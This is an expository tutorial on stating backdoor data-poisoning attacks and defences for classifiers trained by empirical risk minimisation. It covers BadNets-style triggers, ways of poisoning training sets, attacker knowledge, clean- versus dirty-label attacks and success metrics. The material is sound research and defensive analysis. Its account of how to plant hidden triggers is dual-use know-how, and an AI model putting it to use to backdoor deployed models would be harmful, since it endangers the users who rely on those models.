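# How to state a backdoor attack and defence problem for classifiers trained by empirical risk minimisation

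## The learning problem and where a backdoor enters it

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model give an output chosen by the attacker whenever an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger, while leaving the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs intact. Most research concerns classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. The attacker usually corrupts the examples from which the classifier learns.

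In a well-known example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017, *BadNets*) trained a neural network to sort US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To the training images they added copies of stop signs with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom, labelled as speed-limit signs. The resulting network averaged 89.3% accuracy on unmodified images, against 90.0% for a network trained without these copies, and it classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

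They also ran a simpler version of the experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and they tried all 90 ways of making the network classify one digit as another. Error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the backdoor, which classified 99.5% of digits correctly. On images with the bright pixel, the backdoored network failed to output the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time.

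The attacker gains control over when and how the model fails. A user who tests the model on held-out images sees normal accuracy and deploys it. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the user had outsourced the training, so the attacker could change anything about it. In many later theorems, the attacker can only add or alter some of the training examples.

Backdoor attacks are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained model misclassifies them. An attacker who uses adversarial examples has to find a weakness that training happened to leave, whereas a backdoor attacker picks a convenient trigger and then creates the weakness during training.

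Most backdoor attacks corrupt the training data, as does poisoning that lowers overall accuracy. Such poisoning causes errors on ordinary inputs, so a validation set exposes it. A backdoor attacker tries to keep validation accuracy unchanged, so that the attack causes errors only on inputs with the trigger.

### Risk and empirical risk

Let $X$ be the set of possible inputs and $Y$ the finite set of labels. For the digits, $X$ contains every greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels and $Y$ is $\{0,\dots,9\}$. The data distribution $D$ is a probability distribution over pairs $(x,y)$ that represents the ordinary inputs the classifier will receive and their correct labels. A classifier $f_\theta : X \to Y$ depends on a parameter vector $\theta$ (for a neural network, its weights). The hypothesis class $H$ is the set of classifiers $f_\theta$ for all possible values of $\theta$.

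A loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ measures how badly $f_\theta$ does on one example. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 if $f_\theta(x) \neq y$ and 0 otherwise. The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example,

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)],$$

and under the 0-1 loss it is just the probability of a mistake on an ordinary input. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows $D$. The learner has a training set $S$ of $n$ examples and computes the empirical risk instead:

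$$\hat R_S(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing a $\hat\theta$ that minimises this average, sometimes with a regularisation penalty such as $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ added to favour small parameters.

The backdoor enters through the sum. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the poisoned problem as

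$$\hat\theta \in \arg\min_\theta \left( \sum_{(x,y)\in S_{\text{clean}}} \ell(\theta;x,y) \;+ \sum_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\in S_{\text{poison}}} \ell(\theta;\tilde x,\tilde y) \right).$$

*Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) also describes the standard attack as ordinary ERM on the union of the two sets. The learner receives a single list of examples, with no record of which set each came from.

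As a small example, let inputs be points $(x_1, x_2)$ in the plane. Ordinary inputs lie on the horizontal axis, so $x_2 = 0$, with $x_1$ uniform on $[-2,-1]\cup[1,2]$. The correct label is the sign of $x_1$. Let $H$ be the set of linear classifiers $f(x) = \text{sign}(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)$. The trigger raises $x_2$ from 0 to 1, and the attacker wants triggered inputs to be labelled $+1$.

The classifiers $f_A(x) = \text{sign}(x_1)$ and $f_B(x) = \text{sign}(x_1 + 3x_2)$ agree everywhere on the axis, so both have population risk zero. The input $(-2, 0)$ has correct label $-1$, and the trigger moves it to $(-2, 1)$. There $f_A$ still returns $-1$, but $f_B$ computes $-2 + 3 = 1$ and returns $+1$. The same happens for every negative input, since $x_1 + 3$ is always at least 1. So $f_B$ is a perfect backdoored classifier, and no quantity that depends only on $D$ distinguishes it from $f_A$.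 This is a two-dimensional instance of a construction in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021), where the data occupy a lower-dimensional subspace and the trigger points out of it.

### Three things that "minimising" can mean

Theorems about backdoors make different assumptions about how the learner uses the empirical risk, so a result proved under one assumption may not hold under another.

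The first possibility, which Manoj and Blum mostly assume, is that the learner minimises the 0-1 error exactly. This problem usually has many solutions. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) describes ERM as outputting an arbitrary classifier in $H$ that fits the training set perfectly, when one exists. In the plane example, a learner with only clean data could return either $f_A$ or $f_B$. A theorem about this kind of ERM therefore has to hold for every minimiser or state how the learner breaks ties.

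The 0-1 loss is awkward to optimise because it jumps between two values, so practitioners replace it with a surrogate, a better-behaved function of the classifier's score. With labels $\pm1$ and a linear score, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, study the minimiser of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(y_i\, x_i^\top\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $L$ is convex, for instance the logistic loss $L(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$. With $\lambda > 0$ there is exactly one minimiser, and the question of ties disappears. Applied to clean data in the plane, this rule gives $w_2 = 0$: every clean input has $x_2=0$, so $w_2$ has no effect on the loss and any nonzero value only adds to the penalty. A nonzero $w_2$ has to come from the poisoned examples.

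A statement should also specify whether the learner minimises the empirical or the population version of such a loss. Flynn and colleagues treat both. One effect they find is that clean accuracy rises as the attacker strengthens the training trigger. They attribute this to sampling noise that remains when the number of parameters is comparable to the number of examples, a mechanism that an analysis assuming far more examples than parameters misses.

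The loss surface of a neural network is not convex, and Gu and colleagues point out that finding the true minimum is NP-hard in general, so people rely on heuristics such as gradient descent. The result can depend on the starting point, the step size and when training stops. In the plane, gradient descent without a penalty would leave $w_2$ at its starting value, because the gradient in that direction is a sum of terms multiplied by $x_2 = 0$. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) assumes that linear classifiers are trained with a regularised surrogate called the hinge loss, and neural networks with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small.

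The choice can decide whether an attack goes unnoticed. Manoj and Blum give a linear case in which the learner requires every training point to lie at least a set distance from the boundary, and limits the size of the weights accordingly. If the trigger moves inputs by no more than that distance, then with enough clean and poisoned examples no permitted classifier reaches zero loss, which would be a warning if zero loss was expected. Exact 0-1 minimisation has no such limit and can fit poisoned data of this kind with no training errors.

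### What the standard guarantee covers

Learning theory does offer a guarantee for ERM, and it is worth seeing exactly what it says. Its simplest form assumes the realisable setting: some classifier in $H$ makes no errors under $D$. Suppose for a moment that $H$ is finite. A bad classifier, one with risk above $\varepsilon$, labels a random example correctly with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it survives $n$ independent examples without an error with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Adding this up over all of $H$ gives at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$. That is below $\delta$ once

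$$n \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, every classifier in $H$ that fits the training set perfectly has risk at most $\varepsilon$.

Infinite classes need another measure of size. The VC dimension of a two-label class is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Lines in the plane can produce all eight labellings of three points in a triangle, but for no set of four points can they produce all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3; for linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions it is $d+1$. Up to constants, the best possible sample size in the realisable setting is

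$$n \approx \frac{\text{VC}(H) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) obtains this rate with a learner that may return classifiers from outside $H$. For ERM, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the general bound as $(\text{VC}(H)\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, and for some classes the extra $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ factor is unavoidable. Manoj and Blum omit this factor in theorems about ERM, so applying those theorems to an arbitrary class requires restoring it.

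For the plane, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$, natural logarithms and all constants set to one, the shorter formula gives $(3 + 3.0)/0.01$, or about 600 examples, and the ERM formula gives about 1,680. These figures show only the scale, since the true constants are not one.

If no classifier in $H$ is perfect, the argument runs through uniform convergence, which means that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the empirical and population risks differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for all classifiers in $H$ at once. If $\theta^*$ is the best choice in the class, then

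$$R(\hat\theta) \le \hat R_S(\hat\theta) + \varepsilon \le \hat R_S(\theta^*) + \varepsilon \le R(\theta^*) + 2\varepsilon.$$

This requires a sample size of order $(\text{VC}(H) + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, around 60,000 in the same example. Neither version gives much of a guarantee for large neural networks. Ben-David and colleagues note that deep networks can fit even random labels almost perfectly, and a class that can fit every labelling of its $n$ training points has a VC dimension of at least $n$, which makes the bound vacuous.

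### Why the guarantee does not exclude a backdoor

The poisoned examples violate the theory's assumption that every example comes independently from $D$, but this is the smaller part of the problem. Suppose the clean part of the training set is large enough for the realisable guarantee, and ERM finds a classifier with no errors on the clean and poisoned examples together. That classifier also has no errors on the clean part. The guarantee covers every such member of $H$ simultaneously, so the classifier's population risk is at most $\varepsilon$, however the attacker chose the poisoned examples and even if the attacker had seen the clean data first. The theorem therefore still holds, but it only establishes that the backdoored classifier will behave well on ordinary inputs, which is also what the attacker wants.

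The larger part of the problem is that $R$ is an average over $D$. Let $p$ be the probability under $D$ that an input carries the trigger. A population risk of at most $\varepsilon$ limits the error rate among such inputs to $\varepsilon/p$, and if $p = 0$ there is no limit. Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner is always dark in the unmodified digit images, so their bright pixel was a trigger of this kind. Stickers do occur on real stop signs, but if one ordinary image in a thousand had the right sticker, a risk of 0.01 would give $\varepsilon/p = 10$, which restricts nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. Limiting the error rate on stickered signs to 10% would take $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, and the ERM formula then requires roughly 306,000 clean examples even for a class as simple as lines in the plane. A validation set drawn from $D$ doesn't solve this, because it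 estimates the same average.

The distribution $D$ determines the correct labels only where it puts probability, so in the plane example it does not make $+1$ the wrong answer at $(-2, 1)$. To call that answer wrong, we must also assume that the trigger leaves the true label unchanged, just as a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign. Manoj and Blum include this assumption in their definition of an admissible trigger.

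## Specifying what the attacker knows and may change

A threat model describes what an attacker knows and may do. For a backdoor attack, it must specify the trigger, the label the trigger should produce, which examples are poisoned and how many, what the attacker knows, and which parts of training the attacker can change. Two theorems about "an attack with 1% poison" can differ on all of these.

A smaller version of the plane example illustrates these choices. The clean training set has 50 copies of $(1,0)$ labelled $+1$ and 50 copies of $(-1,0)$ labelled $-1$, and $D$ gives each point probability 1/2. The classifiers are $f_w(x)=\text{sign}(w\cdot x)$ with $w=(w_1,w_2)$ and no intercept, and the true labelling function is $h^*(x)=\text{sign}(x_1)$. The trigger adds $(0,1)$ and the target label is $+1$. The attacker adds $m$ copies of $(-1,1)$ labelled $+1$, so each poisoned example is a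 negative input with the trigger and the wrong label.

### The trigger and the target label

The trigger function $\tau: X\to X$ inserts the trigger. For images, Guo and colleagues describe a pattern $v$, a mask that marks the pixels it covers, and a blending ratio $a$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tau(x)_{ij} = \begin{cases} a\,v_{ij} + (1-a)\,x_{ij} & \text{where the mask is 1}\\ x_{ij} & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

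With $a=1$, the pattern overwrites the image, as a sticker does. One attack on face recognition used a pair of black-framed glasses as the pattern, blended into an example image at $a=0.2$. Most theorems use an additive trigger, $\tau(x)=x+v$, whose strength $s$ is the length of $v$. This trigger adds the same $v$ to every input, so the distribution of triggered inputs is a shifted copy of the original. The shift can also depend on the input. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses an attack of this kind, $x+P(x)$.

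The trigger in the training data can differ from the one at test time. Flynn and colleagues let the attacker choose the trigger's strength in training but hold its test strength fixed, because something like the size of a sticker limits it. Peinemann and colleagues use a single poisoned example that is a multiple of a chosen direction rather than an altered copy of a real input, and their test-time trigger adds a multiple of that example to the input. A problem statement that uses one $\tau$ for both stages rules out such attacks.

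The attacker usually picks a single target label $t$, but could instead pick a target labelling function $g:Y\to Y$, for instance one that turns each digit into the next. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) covers both cases by letting the trigger function act on the whole example, sending $(x,y)$ to $(\tau(x), g(y))$.

### Triggers that leave the true label alone

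Suppose the trigger in the example added $(2,0)$ instead of $(0,1)$. It would turn $(-1,0)$ into $(1,0)$, whose correct label is $+1$. Every accurate classifier would then output $+1$, so the "attack" would succeed on all negative inputs without any poison.

Manoj and Blum exclude this through their definition of a patch function, which is their name for $\tau$. A patch function is fully consistent with $h^*$ if

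$$h^*(\tau(x)) = h^*(x)\quad\text{for all } x\in X,$$

and it is $1-\beta$ consistent with $h^*$ on $D$ if

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[h^*(\tau(x)) = h^*(x)\right] = 1-\beta.$$

Adding $(0,1)$ is fully consistent because it doesn't change $x_1$. Adding $(0.5,0)$ is 1-consistent but not fully consistent, because it preserves the labels of $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ but moves $(-0.25,0)$, which has probability zero under $D$, across the boundary. Adding $(2,0)$ gives $\beta=1/2$. Manoj and Blum's main results take $\beta=0$. As in the previous section, clean data may not determine the true label of a triggered input, so consistency has to be assumed.

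If a theorem allows $\beta>0$, it is safer to state consistency for the classes under attack, because $\beta$ is an average over all classes. With ten balanced classes, $\beta=0.05$ allows the trigger to change the true label of half the inputs in one class. Half the successes of an attack aimed at that class could then be correct predictions.

When the classes overlap, a related condition concerns how the clean classifier responds to the trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) model each class as a Gaussian with its own mean. A trigger that points from the source class towards the target class raises the attack success rate even when no training data is poisoned, and a strong enough trigger brings the rate close to 1. They write that this "is not a backdoor", and state their scaling laws for triggers at right angles to the difference between the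 class means, measured relative to the noise.

Some definitions do not require the trigger to preserve labels. Peinemann and colleagues require only that triggered inputs receive the poison label and that the risk on clean data stays bounded. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) allows any constant shift as a trigger. One setting in its simulation has class means at $(-3,0)$ and $(3,0)$, and a trigger of length 5 pointing from the first class towards the second, the target. This trigger moves a typical input from the first class to $(2,0)$, where the target label is the better guess. The paper's bounds still hold in such cases, but a low error on triggered data is evidence of a backdoor only if the trigger preserves labels.

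### Adding, replacing and mixing

The same trigger and label can enter the training set in three ways, each with its own empirical risk.

**Adding.** Manoj and Blum's attacker draws $m$ inputs $x'_j$ from $D$ among those whose label is not $t$, applies the trigger, labels them $t$ and adds them to $n_c$ clean examples. The learner minimises

$$\frac{1}{n_c+m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(\theta;\tau(x'_j),t)\right).$$

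Both groups are independent samples, one from the clean distribution and one from the triggered distribution. A classifier that makes no errors on the whole set makes none on either group, so the realisable guarantee from the previous section applies to each group separately, with $n_c$ controlling the error on clean inputs and $m$ controlling the error on triggered inputs. The required $m$ does not depend on $n_c$, so an attack can succeed even as the poisoned fraction shrinks towards zero. The argument assumes that some classifier in $H$ fits both groups.

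**Replacing.** In the version of Khaddaj and colleagues, the attacker receives a clean set of $n$ examples, picks a subset $I$ containing at most a fraction $\rho$ of them, and overwrites it. For a single target label the learner minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i\notin I}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\sum_{i\in I}\ell(\theta;\tau(x_i),t)\right).$$

This suits worst-case statements. Under the 0-1 loss, overwriting a fraction $\rho$ of the examples changes the empirical risk of any classifier by at most $\rho$. Call the original set $S$, the overwritten set $S'$, the best classifier on the original set $\theta^*$ and the learner's choice $\hat\theta$. Then

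$$\hat R_S(\hat\theta)\le \hat R_{S'}(\hat\theta)+\rho\le \hat R_{S'}(\theta^*)+\rho\le \hat R_S(\theta^*)+2\rho.$$

So replacing 1% of the data can lower ERM's accuracy on the original examples by at most two percentage points, whichever examples the attacker picked. Results that rely on random sampling are harder to get, because if the attacker chooses $I$ after looking at the data, the remaining examples are no longer an independent sample. Yu and colleagues point out that even with random selection, the poisoned set as a whole is not an independent sample from $D$, so they find a subset that is. If the attacker poisons a share $\alpha$ of the target class, their bound on clean error is $(4-2\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ times the training error, plus a term that shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size. For $\alpha=0.5$ the multiplier is 6, but it has no effect if the training error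 is zero.

**Mixing.** Wang and colleagues poison each example independently with probability $\rho$. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if example $i$ is poisoned and 0 otherwise. The empirical risk is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big((1-Z_i)\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+Z_i\,\ell(\theta;\tau(x_i),t)\Big).$$

The training set is an independent sample from the mixture $(1-\rho)\cdot\text{clean}+\rho\cdot\text{backdoor}$, so any result on how fast a learner's risk falls with $n$ applies directly. If the learner's error rate on the mixture is at most $\varepsilon$, its error rate is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$ on clean data and at most $\varepsilon/\rho$ on backdoor data, because the mixture's error rate is the weighted sum of the two and neither term can exceed the total. Wang and colleagues' upper bounds have the same two factors, plus a term for the overlap between clean and triggered inputs.

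This approach is weak when $\rho$ is small. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\rho=0.01$, the backdoor error can be as high as 10%. With one poisoned example in $n$, the factor $1/\rho$ equals $n$, which Peinemann and colleagues criticise as impractical. The number of poisoned examples is also random, so at $n=100$ and $\rho=0.01$ there is a 37% chance of having none.

The running example shows how far the three can differ. Write the loss as $L(y\,w\cdot x)$, as for the surrogates in the previous section. Both clean points contribute $L(w_1)$, and the poisoned point $(-1,1)$ with label $+1$ contributes $L(w_2-w_1)$. Adding poison, or replacing negative examples, gives

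$$(1-\rho)\,L(w_1)+\rho\,L(w_2-w_1).$$

Wang and colleagues' mixture applies the trigger to every class, including inputs that already have the target label. Here that also produces $(1,1)$ labelled $+1$, and the expected empirical risk becomes

$$(1-\rho)\,L(w_1)+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\,L(w_2-w_1)+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\,L(w_1+w_2).$$

At the same nominal rate, only half as much of the data is mislabelled.

### Converting between poisoning rates

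Papers also divide by different totals when they calculate the poisoning rate. Adding 100 poisoned examples to 10,000 clean ones gives $100/10{,}100$, or about 0.99%, whereas replacing 100 of the 10,000 gives exactly 1%. The gap grows with the amount of poison. Adding 10,000 poisoned examples gives 50%, whereas replacing all 10,000 clean ones gives 100%. To reach a rate $\rho$ by adding to $n_c$ clean examples, the attacker needs $m=\rho n_c/(1-\rho)$ poisoned examples.

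The poisoning rate within a class can be much higher than the rate over the whole training set. For example, poisoning half of one of ten balanced classes poisons only 5% of the training set. Guo and colleagues define both an overall and a class poisoning ratio, and readers can't tell from the symbols in the literature which one an author means. Some of these works use $\alpha$ for a poisoning rate and others use it for the trigger strength. In the table, $\rho$ is always a share of the whole training set.

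| Source | Quantity | Meaning | Value of $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum | $m$ | number added to $n_c$ clean examples | $m/(n_c+m)$ |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | $\alpha$ | largest share the attacker may replace | at most $\alpha$ |
| Wang and colleagues | $\rho$ | chance of poisoning each example | $\rho$ on average |
| Flynn and colleagues | $\phi$ | share of the whole set, taken from one class | $\phi$ |
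| Seddik and Seddik | $\pi$ | share of the source class, which is half the data | $\pi/2$ |
| Yu and colleagues | $\alpha$ | share of the target class | $\alpha$ times that class's share of the data |

### Dirty-label and clean-label attacks

A poisoned example $(\tilde x,\tilde y)$ is clean-label if $\tilde y=h^*(\tilde x)$ and dirty-label otherwise. Manoj and Blum require $h^*(\tau(x))\neq t$ for every poisoned example, so their attack is dirty-label. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) study the clean-label case in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, where every label the attacker injects must agree with $h^*$. They consider only the realisable setting because it is unclear what "clean-label" should mean when no classifier in $H$ is perfect.

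Applied papers tend to define "clean-label" by how poisoned examples get their labels. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls an attack clean-label if the poisoned example keeps its original label. Yu and colleagues' attacker selects examples of the target class, adds the trigger and leaves their labels unchanged. Guo and colleagues call an attack clean-label if the legitimate trainer labels the poisoned inputs. These definitions agree with the formal one if the trigger preserves the true label and the trainer labels correctly. Otherwise, a poisoned example can keep its original label even though that label is wrong.

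The distinction changes what can be proved about ERM. Clean-label poison never contradicts $h^*$, so in the realisable setting $h^*$ still fits the poisoned training set perfectly, and exact 0-1 minimisation may return it. No amount of clean-label poison can therefore force every minimiser to contain a backdoor, and whether the learned classifier has one depends on how the learner chooses among the classifiers that fit.

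Blum and colleagues give an example in which an attack's success depends on which ERM the learner uses. The attack targets one chosen test input and is not a backdoor. Each classifier labels an interval of $[0,1]$ positive and the rest negative, and the true label is negative everywhere. One ERM returns the longest positive interval that contains no negative training point. The attacker adds correctly labelled negative points everywhere except around the chosen input, until the gap around it is the longest, and the learner labels that input positive. Another ERM returns the empty interval when it has no positive examples, and this attack has no effect on it.

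In the running example, a clean-label attacker would add $m$ copies of $(1,1)$ labelled $+1$. The classifier $w=(1,0)$ fits all the data and has no backdoor. With a penalised surrogate there are no ties to exploit. Setting the derivatives of

$$\frac{100\,L(w_1)+m\,L(w_1+w_2)}{100+m}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

to zero and subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\lambda(w_1-w_2)=-\frac{100}{100+m}L'(w_1).$$

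For the logistic loss, $L'$ is always negative, so $w_1>w_2$ however large $m$ is. The triggered input $(-1,1)$ has score $w_2-w_1<0$, so the attack fails. But the poison makes $w_2$ positive, so a test-time trigger of strength $s>w_1/w_2$ would succeed. Using a single $\tau$ for training and testing would therefore understate the risk here.

Yu and colleagues face the same problem with neural networks. Clean-label training data contain no triggered inputs from other classes, so a network with low training error may not assign the target label to such inputs. Their bound on the attack's error relies on extra conditions, including that the trigger acts as an adversarial perturbation against a network trained on clean data and is similar across inputs.

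### What the attacker knows

At one extreme, Blum and colleagues let the attacker see the training set, the true labelling function and the test input under attack. Khaddaj and colleagues also let the attacker see the clean training set before choosing what to overwrite. In Manoj and Blum's threat model, the attacker knows $D$, $h^*$ and the class of permitted triggers, but must succeed with high probability over the draw of the clean training set, whatever its size.

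The attacker does not always need full knowledge of $D$. Manoj and Blum consider linear classifiers on data that lie in a low-dimensional subspace, at some distance from the decision boundary. If the surrounding space has enough extra dimensions, a random direction is almost orthogonal to the data and works as a trigger even if the attacker does not know which subspace the data lie in.

Peinemann and colleagues reduce the requirements further. Their attacker on a linear classifier knows no individual training example, only a radius $R$ that contains all the inputs, the number of examples, the learning algorithm with its regularisation, and the range of the classifier's outputs. The first three determine how long the poisoned vector has to be, and the output range sets the multiple of it that the test-time trigger adds. For linear regression the attacker also needs to be able to query the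 poisoned model, and for multilayer networks it also needs a limit on how sharply the output can change around the poisoned example. Earlier proofs that one poisoned example suffices had assumed an attacker who knows the exact training data or its exact distribution. Because this attacker knows so little, the theorem puts no upper limit on the poisoned vector's length. They do not address whether a filter for unusual examples would catch it.

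Assuming that the attacker knows more makes an attack theorem weaker and a defence theorem stronger. A defence theorem that assumes the attacker cannot see the training set therefore gives no guarantee against an attack whose proof assumes the attacker can.

### The attacker's choice as a two-level problem

The attacker chooses the poison, and the learner then runs ERM on the result. Let $\mathcal A$ contain every permitted pair of a trigger $\tau$ and a poisoned set $P$, with the target label fixed. For the adding model, the attacker's problem is

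$$\max_{(\tau,P)\in\mathcal A}\ \text{Success}(\hat\theta,\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\theta\in\arg\min_\theta \hat R_{S_{\text{clean}}\cup P}(\theta).$$

The success measure, defined in the next section, has to reward both the target label on triggered inputs and normal behaviour on clean ones. The constraint is that $\hat\theta$ solves the learner's training problem, so the attacker affects $\hat\theta$ only through the data. The choices described above all go into $\mathcal A$: a limit on the size of $P$, and requirements that $\tau$ preserve labels and that the labels in $P$ be correct. For the replacing model, the overwritten set takes the place of $S_{\text{clean}}\cup P$.

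Knowledge determines the order of the steps. An attacker who sees the clean set $S$ can choose a different $P$ for each one, whereas an attacker who doesn't must choose a single strategy that works well on average:

$$\max_{(\tau,P)}\ \mathbb{E}_S[\text{Success}]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_S\Big[\max_{(\tau,P)}\ \text{Success}\Big].$$

Ties between minimisers also affect whether an attack succeeds. In the running example with the 0-1 loss, an attacker who may assume the most favourable minimiser counts as successful with no poison. If the attack must succeed for every minimiser, it fails at $m=0$ and succeeds from $m=1$, because fitting the poisoned point requires $w_2>w_1>0$.

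All this assumes that the attacker can change only the data, which Guo and colleagues call partial control. The trainer is a separate party who can inspect the training set before using it. Under full control, the attacker is the trainer and can also choose the loss, the optimiser and its settings, so the inner problem becomes part of the attacker's choice. The user can examine only the finished model. Attackers who edit the weights directly skip the inner problem, so a proof that ERM cannot learn a certain backdoor does not apply to them.

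## Defining and measuring a successful attack

A backdoor attack succeeds if the trained classifier still works on ordinary inputs and gives the target label on inputs with the trigger. Each condition concerns a probability under $D$. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) writes the clean accuracy (CA) and the attack success rate (ASR) of a classifier $f$ as

$$\text{CA}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x)=y],\qquad \text{ASR}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(\tau(x))=t \mid y\neq t].$$

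Clean accuracy is one minus the population risk under the 0-1 loss. The ASR is how often $f$ returns $t$ when the trigger is added to an ordinary input whose correct label is not $t$. In the running example, $w=(1,2)$ scores 1 on both measures, while $w=(1,0)$ has a clean accuracy of 1 and an ASR of 0. A classifier that returns $t$ for every input also has an ASR of 1, so the ASR means little without the clean accuracy. Yet Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found that fewer than half of the 183 defence papers they surveyed reported clean accuracy.

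A definition of success also needs thresholds. Let $f_p$ be the classifier trained on the poisoned data and $f_c$ the one that the same learner produces from clean data. A natural pair of conditions is

$$\text{CA}(f_p)\ge \text{CA}(f_c)-\eta,\qquad \text{ASR}(f_p)\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

The choice of $\eta$ can determine whether an attack counts as successful. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested FLIP, an attack that changes training labels but not the images. They changed 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The resulting network labelled 99.73% of triggered trucks as deer, but its clean accuracy was 89.47%, against 92.57% for a network trained on correct labels. Because clean accuracy fell by 3.10 percentage points, the attack succeeds if $\eta$ is five points but fails if it is one.

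### Four formal definitions

Manoj and Blum set the attacker a goal with two parameters, $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ and $\delta$. For every size of clean training set, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of that set, ERM must return a classifier $\hat h$ with

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[\hat h(\tau(x))=t \mid h^*(x)\neq t\right]\ge 1-\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}.$$

Every poisoned example must also carry the trigger and a wrong label, and some classifier in $H$ must fit the clean and poisoned examples together without error. They do not list high clean accuracy as a condition, but remark that it follows from uniform convergence once the clean set is large enough.

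A classifier that fits a small clean set and all the poison can still mislabel many ordinary inputs. Suppose the linear classifiers of the running example have an intercept and the clean set is a single positive example. The classifier that always returns $+1$ fits this example and all the poison. It meets the condition on triggered inputs but mislabels half of all ordinary inputs. Manoj and Blum's theorems that successful backdoor attacks exist avoid this problem by requiring a minimum number of clean examples.

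Khaddaj and colleagues define success for any learning algorithm. Write $\text{Perf}(S\to S')$ for the average performance on a set $S'$ of a model trained on $S$, and let $\tilde S$ be the poisoned version of $S$. Their two conditions are

$$\text{Perf}(\tilde S\to\tau(S'))\ \text{is large},\qquad \text{Perf}(\tilde S\to S')\approx\text{Perf}(S\to S').$$

They call these effectiveness and imperceptibility. Here $\tau$ also replaces the label, so good performance on $\tau(S')$ means that the classifier gives the attacker's label. They leave the thresholds, the choice of $S'$ and the performance measure to the user. They use the margin as their own measure, which is roughly how far the right label's score exceeds the others. An average margin does not determine a success rate. If half the triggered inputs have margin 10 and half have margin $-1$, the average is 4.5 and the attack works half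 the time. If all of them have margin 1, the average is lower but the attack always works.

Wang and colleagues consider a learner that estimates the probability of each of two labels. Their clean risk $r^{\text{cl}}_n(f)$ is the expected loss between this estimate and the true probability, averaged over training sets of size $n$. The backdoor risk $r^{\text{bd}}_n(f)$ is the same quantity on triggered inputs, for which the right answer is the target label with certainty. An attack succeeds if

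$$\max\{r^{\text{cl}}_n(f_p),\, r^{\text{bd}}_n(f_p)\}\lesssim r^{\text{cl}}_n(f_c),$$

where $a_n\lesssim b_n$ means that $\limsup_{n\to\infty} a_n/b_n\le C$ for some constant $C$. In words, the poisoned model must learn both tasks at least as fast, up to a constant, as a clean model learns the ordinary one.

Yu and colleagues say the attacker wants two errors to be small, the clean population error $\Pr[f(x)\neq y]$ and the poison population error $\Pr[f(\tau(x))\neq t]$. They set no threshold for either error and don't compare either with that of a clean model, so their definition can rank attacks but doesn't determine whether an attack succeeded.

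| Source | Clean inputs | Triggered inputs | Triggered inputs that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum | no listed condition | target label with probability at least $1-\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ | those whose true label is not $t$ |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | performance close to the clean model's | performance "large" | any chosen set |
| Wang and colleagues | risk within a constant factor of the clean model's | risk within a constant factor of the clean model's clean risk | all classes |
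| Yu and colleagues | small error | small error | all classes |

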